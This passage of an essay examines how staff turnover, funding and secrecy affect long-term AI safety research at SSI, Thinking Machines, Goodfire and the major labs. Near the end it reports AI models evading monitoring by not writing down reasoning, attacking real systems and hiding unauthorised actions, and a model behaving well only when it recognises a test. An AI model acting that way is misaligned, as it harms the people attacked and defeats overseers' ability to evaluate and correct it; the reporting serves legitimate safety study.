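Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after Sutskever formally left OpenAI. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", as Fortune (2024) reported. Gross, the chief executive, left for Meta about a year later, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy SSI. Sutskever, who set the research direction, stayed and took over as chief executive, and Levy became president.

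SSI has had plenty of money. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). That comes to about $160 million for each of its roughly 50 employees. The rounds were seven and 15 months apart, so Sutskever has had to persuade investors less often than Superalignment had to justify its quarterly computing budget. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia decided to invest after a rare look at SSI's secret research, and that both companies expect the deal to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold.

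By 25 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product or paper. It had lasted 29 months, nearly three times as long as Superalignment, so the plan has worked if judged only by time, but outsiders cannot tell what SSI has produced. FutureSearch estimates a 40% chance that SSI will publish nothing before the end of 2028. This secrecy also makes the research fragile. When Superalignment broke up, other groups could continue from its papers and code, but if SSI broke up, the field would have only what its 50 people remembered and were free to discuss.

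Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 to build AI products that people can adapt to their own needs. Within two years, the lab lost four co-founders. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team, and Lilian Weng left later that year.

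Money seems to have been the main cause of the January departures from Thinking Machines. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, quote a former OpenAI researcher as saying that OpenAI was offering people "insane packages" to return. Young labs pay largely in shares that may never be worth anything, while Google and Meta can offer shares that staff can sell within months. New labs may also struggle to get enough processors. Unclear product plans had frustrated some employees, though the same source said the company had since dealt with this. Some people may have left because products came too slowly, unlike Leike, who left OpenAI because it put products first. A company that frees its researchers from deadlines will lose some of those who like to release products.

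In July 2026, six months after the January departures, Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that it trained from scratch and that anyone can download and adapt (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). By November it was preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, although a third of the team had left (Statsenko, *Startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati prepares to raise $5 billion*, 2026). At OpenAI's ordinary departure rate, about 30% of a group would leave in the same 21 months. The true rate at Thinking Machines was probably higher, since many employees joined after the start and had less time to leave. Still, losing a third of the staff looks less like a collapse than it did in the January headlines.

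Goodfire took a third approach, which was to sell something useful early. According to Contrary Research, its co-founder Eric Ho argued in December 2023 that companies could grow faster than non-profits and bring money from different sources into safety research. He also argued that start-ups working on short-term safety problems would end up well placed to work on long-term ones. The company raised $50 million within a year of its founding, and its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026.

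| Company | Source of a longer horizon | Known losses at the top | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Large investments and no planned early products | One of three co-founders | About $8 billion raised; nothing released |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Large investments and some products | Four co-founders | One large open model; preparing to raise $5 billion |
| Goodfire | Customers for its research tools | None reported | Independent; working inside OpenAI |

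Cammarata's essay supports Ho's argument, because it followed many months of basic research on how neurons work, some of it on a twelve-year-old image model that no customer is likely to ask about. But the contract with OpenAI is for monitoring and debugging training runs, and paying customers can push a small company towards short-term problems, just as product launches do at a large one. Because Goodfire chose to stay independent, at least a reorganisation at OpenAI can't dissolve it.

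Founding a company therefore protects a project against some kinds of interruption better than others. No manager could reassign Sutskever's researchers to a healthcare team, but a richer competitor could hire away the chief executive within a year, and the research still depended on another company's processors. Olah's case may be the strongest argument for founding a company. Counting from the start of the circuits work, his research line has now been at Anthropic longer than it was at Google and OpenAI combined, and nearly as long even counting all of his time at both. Anthropic, though, pays for its research by building and selling the models its researchers study.

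### Evidence that moves spread knowledge

Economists have mostly studied mobility through patents. A patent cites earlier inventions, so if a company hires an engineer and then begins to cite the engineer's former employer more often, it has probably learned something from the recruit. Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu used this method in *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003) to study engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. The new employers learned most when they were not tied to their established ways of working, when the recruit's expertise was far from their own, and when the recruit worked outside their main business. These conditions fit a new company like Anthropic in 2021, or a lab hiring its first interpretability researcher, better than they fit a large lab adding a person to an established team.

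The old employer can also learn from the move. Rafael Corredoira and Lori Rosenkopf found in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (2010) that semiconductor companies became more likely to cite the patents of firms that had hired their people away. The effect was stronger when the two firms were far apart, presumably because neighbouring firms have other ways to hear about each other's work. Former colleagues keep talking and follow what their friends do next. OpenAI's use of sparse autoencoders after Anthropic's work on them looks similar, although OpenAI could simply have read the papers.

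Whether moves help overall depends on whether the hiring firm gains more than the old employer loses. In *Does the Mobility of R&D Labor Increase Innovation?* (2015), Ulrich Kaiser, Hans Christian Kongsted and Thomas Rønde found that moves of research staff between Danish companies from 1999 to 2004 raised the total number of patents at the old and new employers combined. The gain was largest when people came from companies that already patented a lot, and those companies also benefited when a former employee joined another company active in patenting. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that moves help a field as a whole. However, the moves were not random, and the study measured only patents, so it would miss losses such as a deception detector that stops working because nobody remembers why 60 questions are missing.

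More of a research line survives when its researchers move together than when they move separately. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Ramin Baghai, Rui Silva and Luofu Ye studied American inventors whose employers had gone bankrupt. Inventors who had relied heavily on teamwork became less productive afterwards than those who had not, but the loss was smaller when teammates moved to the same new employer. Bankruptcy is useful evidence because it breaks up good teams as well as bad ones. The result suggests that Burns, Kirchner and Leike gained something by ending up together at Anthropic, as did Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz by returning to OpenAI together. A group departure is the worst case for the employer they leave, because the people best able to reconstruct what a colleague knew leave at the same time.

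A prominent researcher's absence can also make room for others. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published fewer papers in those fields, while papers by people who had never worked with them increased by nearly a tenth. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active in the field.

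This effect is probably much weaker when researchers change employers than when they die, because those who move are still active. Someone who joined OpenAI's interpretability team in 2021 may have had more freedom without Olah as a manager, but still had to publish in a field that Olah helped to lead. Cammarata, who challenged superposition, was a former close collaborator of Olah's rather than a newcomer.

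March's simulation of turnover gives a reason why moves between labs could be especially useful. The simulated newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. The organisation still gained, because its shared rules already contained most of what the veterans knew but not everything the newcomers believed. A researcher from a rival lab knows far more than March's newcomers and brings just as many unfamiliar beliefs. The benefit would fade if the same few dozen people kept moving between the same few labs, because they would eventually all learn the same rules.

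### Whether moves concentrate safety expertise

Critics of these moves worry less about lost time than about safety at the labs researchers leave. If safety researchers keep leaving labs they distrust for the one they trust, the labs they leave will go on training powerful models with fewer people to notice what is wrong with them. Two of the three lines described here are now at Anthropic. SignalFire's figures show that engineers in general also move from OpenAI to Anthropic far more often than the reverse, though this is only weak evidence about safety researchers.

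When safety researchers move from one lab to another, the lab they leave can lose more than the new lab gains. Suppose 20 safety researchers work at two labs, and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw in their own lab's model. With ten at each lab, each lab has a 65% chance of catching the flaw. If eight move, leaving 18 at one lab and two at the other, the first lab's chance rises by 20 percentage points to 85%, but the second's falls by 46 points to 19%. The average drops to 52% because each additional researcher raises a lab's chance by less than the one before.

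That calculation assumes the labs share nothing. If every discovery at one lab also helped the other, all 20 people would in effect be working for both, and each lab would have an 88% chance however the researchers were divided. The harm from concentrating researchers at one lab therefore depends heavily on publication. It is small for debate theory, where anybody can use a new proof, and for weak-to-strong methods, which academic groups took up within a year or two. Research on flaws in an unreleased model suffers more, because only people inside the lab can do it. Stricter publishing rules at DeepMind and complete secrecy at SSI both increase the harm.

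The arithmetic also assumes that each researcher is equally useful at either lab, but OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had too little computing power to pursue its more ambitious ideas. If researchers have a 2% chance of noticing the flaw at their old lab and would have a 10% chance at the new one, the old lab loses little when they leave. People who left OpenAI over its priorities could reasonably argue that they couldn't protect anyone by staying. The counter-argument is that a lab's priorities can change, and somebody has to be there to take advantage when they do. OpenAI badly wanted interpretability research in the summer of 2026, years after Olah had left.

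Researchers who leave to found their own lab can also add a competitor to the AI race. Anthropic's founders did so when they built large models in order to study their safety. The mobility studies cannot settle whether the research gained from Anthropic outweighs that effect, which is a much larger dispute than one about staffing.

Outside groups may be a partial remedy. Goodfire's researchers can examine OpenAI's models without becoming OpenAI employees, and could do the same for another lab next year. METR, a former OpenAI researcher's organisation, will investigate misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It will have access to training checkpoints and set its own priorities within agreed limits, though on terms that OpenAI negotiated. An outside team that works with both labs counts at both in the arithmetic above.

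But such a team can't fully replace a departing researcher. The job involves finding flaws and then persuading colleagues to delay a release or spend a month on repairs. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will decide what to do with its findings, so the arrangement works only if OpenAI still employs people who understand the findings and whom its managers will listen to.

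## Whether researchers choose projects they expect to finish before leaving

Turnover can also keep long projects from being started. If Mei, from the hypothetical team, expects to leave within two years, she has a reason to choose work she can finish by then. She might write a series of short papers instead of one long study, and her lab would have no abandoned project or missing files to alert it to the effect.

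### A model of the choice

Suppose a project takes T years and is worth B to the researcher who completes it. With a constant departure rate h, the researcher is still there at the end with probability e^(-hT), and otherwise keeps only the portable share, r. The expected payoff is

B[e^(-hT) + r(1 - e^(-hT))]

Researchers who leave keep the credit for papers they have finished and can start something new at their next job, so leaving puts only the project in progress at risk.

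Suppose Mei can do either eight six-month projects, worth 1 each, or one four-year project, worth B. At OpenAI's departure rate of 0.20 a year, she has a 90% chance of completing a short project she starts and a 45% chance of completing the long one. If none of the work is portable, the expected payoff is 8 × 0.905, or 7.24, for the eight short projects and 0.449B for the long one. The long project has the higher expected payoff only if B is above about 16, twice the combined value of the short ones.

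If Mei could take half of an unfinished project's value with her, the long project would have to be worth about 10.5. If she could take all of it, the long project would have to be worth only 8, because she would lose nothing by leaving.

| Yearly rate at which researchers leave the project | Nothing portable | Half portable | Everything portable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (Anthropic's departure rate) | 11.8 | 9.5 | 8 |
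| 0.20 (OpenAI's departure rate) | 16.1 | 10.5 | 8 |
| 0.50 (invented, to include reassignment) | 46 | 12.5 | 8 |

The last row allows for reassignments, which retention figures leave out. At a rate of 0.50, a researcher stays on a project for two years on average. OpenAI's Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams both lasted less than two years.

The model somewhat overstates the case against long projects. If Mei loses her long project after a year, she can spend the other three years on short ones. Allowing for this lowers the figure of 16 to about 12. The model also treats her departure as random, although she could turn down a job offer to finish the project. The formula therefore fits dismissals and reorganisations better than voluntary moves.

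Researchers can also divide a long project into parts that are useful on their own. Chris Olah's long-running interpretability research, for instance, produced papers throughout. A preference for short projects may therefore change how researchers organise a line of work without ending it. The projects most at risk are those that have no value until they are complete, such as some software tools.

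### Who bears the loss

Published work has a much higher r than internal tools, because researchers keep getting credit for it after they leave, while the tools stay with the old lab. The model therefore predicts that theorists will be more willing than toolmakers to start long projects. It also predicts that stricter limits on publishing will push researchers towards shorter projects, even if nobody leaves any sooner.

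When a researcher leaves before finishing a project, the lab's loss differs from the researcher's because colleagues may be able to finish it. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind's interpretability team expecting to work as an individual researcher. The lead stepped down a few months later, and the team continued with Nanda in charge.

Replacing r with the share of an unfinished project's value that Mei's colleagues could rescue gives the value at which the lab should prefer that she choose the four-year project. If they could rescue 80%, that value is about 8.8. If Mei could take none of an unfinished project's value with her, she should prefer the four-year project only if it is worth at least 16, or 12 after the correction. If the project is worth 11, the lab would gain from it, but Mei would be sensible to avoid it.

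Ruth may also want to start a long project when the lab would be better off with short ones. If she could take her whole project to a new company and nobody at the lab could continue it without her, she would accept a long project worth just over 8, while the lab would be better off with short ones unless the long project was worth 16. A manager who doubts that Ruth will stay may refuse to fund work that she is eager to begin.

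AI may make it easier for others to pick up unfinished work. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete research agenda is worth having, because AI-assisted researchers or early AI researchers working alone could take it up later. If that is right, the share of unfinished work that others can rescue will rise. Mei would benefit only if she got some credit for the result or cared about it for its own sake.

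### Scientists with long and forgiving support

Economists have not tested this model on AI researchers, but they have studied scientists whose jobs or funding were more secure than others'. Most of these studies measure whether scientists take risks, not whether they start long projects, and a risky experiment can be short. Still, risky projects and long ones both suit someone who will keep their post if the first year produces nothing.

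*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes. The prizewinners depended much more on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Most Howard Hughes appointments were for five years. The institute usually renews them at least once, lets scientists change direction, and keeps paying for two years after it drops someone. An NIH grant pays for a specified project, typically for three to five years.

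The institute's first review was also lenient. It ended 15.5% of appointments, compared with 28.3% at the second review, and a scientist's recent publications clearly affected only the second decision. In Gustavo Manso's theory, on which the study is based, this combination encourages people to try new approaches because they can fail early without losing their jobs but still have a reason to succeed in the end.

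After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and their number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The scientists also changed subjects more and used newer research terms. They published 35% more "flops", meaning papers with a lower citation rank than anything they had written before the appointment. The economists took the flops as a sign of riskier work, but total output rose by about as much, so flops may not have become a larger share of the scientists' papers.

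For about three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate. The Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four to five years. At OpenAI's departure rate, 37% to 45% of new hires would stay that long. A lab that copied the programme might lose most of its researchers before it saw any benefit, unless the longer guarantee persuaded more of them to stay.

The economists also asked eight current and former Howard Hughes scientists how they had used their freedom. Some waited until their first renewal before trying something new, which fits the model's prediction that researchers put off uncertain work until they feel secure. Others were eager to start at once. Eight people are too few to show which response is more common.

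The main weakness of the comparison is that the institute chose its scientists for their promise. According to the blog Nintil, the institute's scientists already had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners before their appointments, and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers. This increase is much smaller than 96%, although the simple comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the groups. The description of NIH grants was also out of date, according to Nintil, because fewer than one in ten now last three years or less.

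Even if the appointments caused the change, they offered the scientists more money, more freedom and better advice as well as time. The scientists published no more papers per dollar than the NIH group. The study is fairly good evidence that generous long-term support leads established scientists to change what they work on, but it can't show how much of this comes from knowing that they will still have their jobs in five years.

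### A longer grant or a safer job

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated the effect of a grant's length from the effect of its size by asking professors about hypothetical grants. They emailed about 132,000 academics in the United States and analysed answers from 4,175 professors who did research. Each professor read about a grant worth between $100,000 and $2 million and lasting from two to ten years, with the amount and length set at random. The professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, which included taking on riskier projects and working faster.

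Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had academic tenure. When the length of the grant doubled, the share choosing riskier projects rose by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among those without tenure. The average effect across all professors was too small to distinguish from zero.

Professors' choices about speed are more relevant to whether people choose short projects. Professors with longer grants were somewhat less likely to say they would work faster, whether or not they had tenure. Going from a two-year grant to a ten-year one lowered the share choosing speed by about nine percentage points, from an average of 36%. Funders rarely make changes that large. For more realistic changes of 15% to 30% in a grant's length or size, Myers and Tham estimate an effect of only one or two percentage points on any of the choices.

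Professors without tenure may face job reviews so soon that a longer grant makes little difference. Secure funding helps more when the researcher's job is also secure. Suppose Mei is a researcher on a four-year project, and her lab raises the chance that the project stays funded throughout from 50% to 80%. If she is certain to keep her job, her chance of finishing rises by 30 points. If she has only a 45% chance of still being there, it rises from 22.5% to 36%, or 13.5 points. A lab that promises four years of computing power to people who expect to leave in two should expect few of them to plan four-year projects.

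The professors also valued the size of a grant far more than its length. They would on average have given up about $57,000, or 7%, of a grant of about $780,000 to make it last another year. Many of them presumably expected to win other grants later, so their work could have continued after one grant ended. A safety researcher who needs an unreleased model has fewer alternatives, since only one company can provide it.

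Only 3.3% of the professors who received the email completed the survey, though those who did were similar to the rest in grants and publications. A larger problem is that they were describing what they would do, and their answers had no consequences for them. However, the survey varied the length of the grant independently of everything else, whereas the Howard Hughes scientists, who made real choices, had several advantages at once. The small effects in the survey are therefore a reason to doubt that extra time alone produced the large effects in the Howard Hughes study.

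### Before and after a permanent post

A permanent academic post (tenure) removes most of the risk of losing a job, so comparing academics' research before and after they receive one offers another test. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015. They compared each person's work in the five years before tenure and the five years after.

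Publication rates rose steeply until about the year before the tenure decision and then stopped rising. They stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology but fell in mathematics, economics and several social sciences. The same turning point appeared whether people received tenure six years after their doctorate or fourteen, so ordinary ageing is unlikely to explain it. Tripodi and colleagues found no such turning point among researchers outside the tenure system, including some in government laboratories. Academics therefore seem to time their output to suit the tenure decision.

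The evidence on what they chose to study is weaker. After tenure, academics wrote more papers that drew on unusual combinations of earlier research, and about two-thirds took up at least one new topic. Nearly all of them also continued with an old one. Novelty rose gradually, with no obvious jump at promotion, so the rise may partly reflect experience or a slow loss of interest in old subjects. But projects begun just after tenure would have taken a few years to appear in print, which would hide a sudden change of plans.

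After tenure, a smaller share of academics' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field, and the number of such papers generally fell too. Among the later papers, those on new topics did better than those that continued old ones. Many academics may have had little left to discover in their earlier subject.

In the Howard Hughes study, by contrast, the number of highly cited papers rose, possibly because the institute still reviewed its scientists every few years and could drop them. Tenured professors face no such review. The Howard Hughes scientists also had more money, and the two studies differ in too many ways to show whether the reviews made the difference. If they did, a lab that wanted good long projects would have to review results eventually, but not in the first year or two.

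### How reviewers treat risky work

Researchers have less reason to choose low-risk projects if their reviewers reward ambition. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 rounds of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015 to see which grants the agency renewed. They used each grant's first papers as evidence of how risky the work was, and adjusted for the characteristics of the scientist, the grant and the institution.

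| Measure of risk | Lower renewal rate for the riskiest tenth than for the safest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The work challenged earlier research | 11.1 |
| Its papers ranged from very highly to very rarely cited | 9.5 |
| It departed from the scientist's own earlier work | 6.9 |
| It differed from what similar scientists were studying | 4.0 |

On the first measure, the riskiest grants were about a quarter less likely to be renewed. The penalty was larger for scientists with little experience and in newer areas of research, where reviewers have the least reason to be confident about what will fail. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that were cited more often in patents. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that the penalty may be too harsh, although some caution about risky work is reasonable.

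Novel work was more likely to be renewed, so scientists could satisfy reviewers with projects that were novel but likely to succeed.

These results are correlations, and some of the risky projects may have lost their funding because they had gone badly. The study also leaves out unfunded applications and grants that produced no papers. A scientist who expected to lose a renewal might never have applied, and that kind of choice matters most here. In a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a programme known for quick decisions, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies placed fewer demands on them.

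In the model, Mei is equally likely to lose her position whichever project she chooses. If managers behave like NIH reviewers, they are more likely to reassign her when an ambitious project has produced nothing after a year, so h is higher for the long project than for the short ones. She then has reason to avoid the long project both because it takes longer and because it makes the time she has less certain.

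A lab might respond by starting many projects and ending the weakest early. Nintil describes a 2015 mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and others in which this policy produces the most breakthroughs. The blog objects that the model starts with a fixed pool of projects, while real scientists propose what they think will get funded. If a researcher knows that her lab cuts any project without results after six months, she will not propose one that needs two years. Her managers could then correctly judge all the long proposals they receive to be weak, because the good ones were never submitted.

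### What safety researchers say about choosing projects

No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers how long they expected to stay in a job and compared their answers with the projects they chose. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers the backgrounds, personalities and views of about 125 alignment researchers, and *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about the field's overall strategy. Farewell statements are not much help either, since Jan Leike and Miles Brundage explained why they were leaving OpenAI rather than which projects they had decided not to start while there.

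The most detailed account of how a safety researcher picks projects is *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview with Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Perez says he often starts with a quick experiment, sometimes only a few messages to a model, and writes up a day's results for colleagues to criticise. He considers it a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day, because the researcher can't run it overnight and have the answer in the morning, or if a project needs a month of preparation before its first result.

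That is close to what the model would predict for someone who expected to leave soon, but Perez's stated reason is that fast experiments let researchers find out sooner whether an idea works. In one project, Perez had been paying people to write test questions for AI models, and each round took about a week. Perez then got a language model to write the questions instead, and had a large set of working tests within a weekend.

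Perez's advice also concerns the length of an experiment more than the length of a project. A team could spend four years on one question and still get a result every morning. Perez allows exceptions, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This method became a standard way to train chatbots, but OpenAI's alignment team may have needed many months of work to get it started, so strictly following the rule about a month's preparation could have prevented its development.

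In the discussion below the interview, one critic described the approach as starting with whatever looks quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. The critic expected this to produce papers reliably but change very little, since someone else would probably have done similar work anyway. Perez replied that several existing research agendas are promising and mainly need more people to carry them out, and that anyone who disagrees should ignore the advice. Neither mentioned turnover, and their underlying disagreement was about whether the field lacks ideas or people to test them.

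Other advice might lead researchers to choose short projects even if they had permanent jobs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems where researchers have an advantage and can measure progress by experiment. *you should delay engineering heavy research* recommends against any bigger project without a clear reason to do it now, because AI is speeding up research and a later project may overtake an earlier one. So even if safety researchers do favour short projects, turnover may not be the cause.

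Perez also gives a reason to prefer longer projects. On every project, a newcomer has to spend a fixed amount of time reading the papers, attending the meetings and learning the code before contributing much. Perez suggests that a new researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project may produce almost nothing, while one who spends 60 benefits from keeping the whole project in mind.

Suppose Mei needs a month to get started on any project. A six-month project then gives her five productive months, and a four-year project gives her 47. If value depends only on productive months, the long project is worth 9.4 short ones. That is enough to justify it if everything is portable. If only half is portable, the long project would have to be worth 10.5 short ones at OpenAI's departure rate and 9.5 at Anthropic's, so at Anthropic's rate she would be almost indifferent. Small changes in job security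 could therefore change her decision in a case like this, but not if the long project were worth 30 short ones.

A better test would copy Myers and Tham's design. It could ask researchers at several labs to choose between a short project and a long one, and randomly vary the guaranteed length of their jobs, their access to computing power and their freedom to publish. The answers would be hypothetical, but they would show whether a longer job guarantee alone changes the choice. Asking new recruits how long they expect to stay and then recording which projects they start would be more convincing. Even then, researchers who want to do long projects may look for stable labs, so expected stay and project length could be correlated without short stays causing short projects.

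### Mission, reputation and wealth

Safety researchers may care less about finishing a project themselves than the model assumes. If Mei mainly wants AI deception solved, whether or not she solves it herself, she would count whatever her colleagues could rescue as part of her own payoff. If they could rescue 80%, a four-year project would have to be worth only about 8.8 to her, the same as to the lab. But commitment to the mission could also shorten her stay. A researcher who might resign on principle, as Leike did, has to allow for that when planning four years ahead.

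An unfinished project hurts a researcher less if they have a reputation outside the lab, since that reputation helps them find the next job quickly, as Leike did. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that in a small, fast-growing field people can very quickly become some of its most experienced researchers. Employers hire such people for their skills and judgement, which remain even if the last project failed.

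But researchers without a reputation have to build one, and the quickest way is to publish. Academics publish more and more as their tenure decisions approach, and junior safety researchers may do the same before they look for their next job. The effect of short stays should therefore be stronger for Mei than for Ruth. That would be a particular problem for long projects, because the researchers with the most working years left would have the strongest reasons to avoid them.

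Wealth could also weaken the effect. Someone who owns valuable shares in a lab can risk a failed project, and perhaps a year without a salary. Myers and Tham found that more cautious professors cared more about the length of a grant relative to its size, so people who feel financially safe may care less about how long their funding is guaranteed. But wealth also makes it easier to quit, while shares that an employee receives only by staying make it harder. Azoulay and colleagues mention a study by Lerner and Wulf of the heads of corporate research laboratories, which found that more deferred pay was associated with more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives had no clear association with patent citations.

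Mission and reputation probably don't remove the effect entirely. The Howard Hughes scientists were already well known, and most held or were close to getting permanent university posts. They presumably cared about their subjects as much as safety researchers care about theirs. Yet they still seem to have changed direction when they got longer support, and some waited for a renewal before they did. Other people take the risk without any guarantee. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and its reviewers advised him to drop the third because they thought it would almost certainly fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no good results in time. He had strong evidence after four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Scientists who took the same risk and failed are much harder to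 find, so his case doesn't show how often it succeeds.

Finally, many researchers at AI labs don't choose their own projects. If managers choose, Mei's plans matter less than how long her managers expect her and her colleagues to stay. A manager at OpenAI who assumed the usual departure rate would expect to lose more than half the team within four years. If nobody else could take over the work, that manager would have the same reason as Mei to choose the eight short projects, even if everyone on the team privately intended to stay.

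## Other reasons long projects are cut short: urgency, weak results and product demands

Of the four companies that SignalFire measured, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the largest shares of their new hires for two years. Yet the interpretability teams at both have moved away from long efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks. DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, citing disappointing results and the rapid progress of AI. Anthropic's team followed a year later, citing safety problems in current models. If these explanations are right, researchers can shorten their plans even when they don't expect to leave.

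### Anthropic's move towards earlier results

The Anthropic team used to focus mainly on breaking a model into components that people can interpret, then describing how those components work together to produce its behaviour. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that over the previous year the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

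Anthropic urgently needs tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Developers look for misbehaviour by reading a model's answers and written reasoning. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

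Recent incidents have also created work for the team. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, a question well suited to interpretability. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, because efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow situations.

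The team still does basic research. It studies how models think and how the effects of training generalise, and it has begun to describe a model's thinking at levels other than its smallest components. It also still builds tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 presented a new kind of sparse autoencoder and called the technique valuable, and in October Ayonrinde and Lindsey published their improved method for reading concepts out of a model's middle layers.

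The new horizon is much shorter than turnover would require. At Anthropic's measured departure rate, about 85% of staff would still be there after 18 months, and half would still be there after six years, which is long enough to finish four 18-month projects in a row.

Turnover may still have had an effect, because the interpretability team's departure rate may differ from the company's. A team's priorities also depend on who sets them. In 2025 Google DeepMind described a group of five under Lindsey at Anthropic that was already doing this more practical kind of research. The 2026 update may partly reflect that group's approach spreading to the rest of the team, which could happen without anyone leaving.

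### Sparse autoencoders and DeepMind's change of course

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At any point inside a language model, its activity is a list of numbers, x, often thousands of them, and a single number usually plays a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, f, in which almost every entry is zero. It then uses the few remaining entries to rebuild an approximation of the original, x̂. In a common version, training minimises

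‖x - x̂‖² + βΣ|fᵢ|

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, the second penalises using many entries at once, and β sets the balance between them. Ideally, each active entry will stand for one readable concept, such as a particular city.

DeepMind's researchers judged their autoencoders by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity with a given number of active entries. They found designs that did better on this measure, but they didn't know how much error was acceptable or what the rebuilt activity still left out. When they made an autoencoder larger, it captured concepts that the smaller one had missed. Google DeepMind reports that its team learned little about whether autoencoders could make all of a model's activity readable in the first six months after Anthropic published an influential 2023 paper on the method.

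The errors were also large when measured in computing power. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that when a researcher replaces the activity at one point in a language model with an autoencoder's rebuilt version, the model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit means doing this at several layers at once, which can make the model still worse. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this seemed true, though it is hard to convert such losses into computing power accurately.

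The team learned more once it tried autoencoders on practical tasks. It had expected them to help build classifiers that would stay accurate on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. They also did poorly at removing selected knowledge from a model. The day after the team announced its change of course, Nanda gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that began with case studies that had influenced Nanda's view of how to do research.

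One of the team's main examples came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Lindsey's group subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The group had found this direction by comparing the model's activity on just two prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the field's years of work on them.

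Autoencoders helped researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a hidden goal or signs that a model represents whether it has facts about a person. The DeepMind team still thought them useful for that, but not enough to justify the share of the field working on them.

Researchers faced other difficulties besides autoencoders. When researchers disable part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate and hide the effect. Modern AI agents also use tools and act over many steps, which makes their behaviour harder to trace to particular components. Google DeepMind concluded that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach, though it might succeed with more time and money.

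The team also took the possibility of artificial general intelligence within two to five years seriously enough to particularly value research that would prove useful in that window. But it would have wanted quicker feedback even if such systems were 20 years away, because it thinks research goes faster when people can test their progress. Its researchers now try to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is promising. The team answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether it was just giving up. It had given up on complete reverse-engineering but felt more hopeful about making advanced AI go well.

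### What the shares of safety papers show

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how little AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities, also measured which subjects safety papers cover. Between 2020 and 2025, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, and interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. These figures for the wider field can look like evidence that researchers are abandoning slow subjects.

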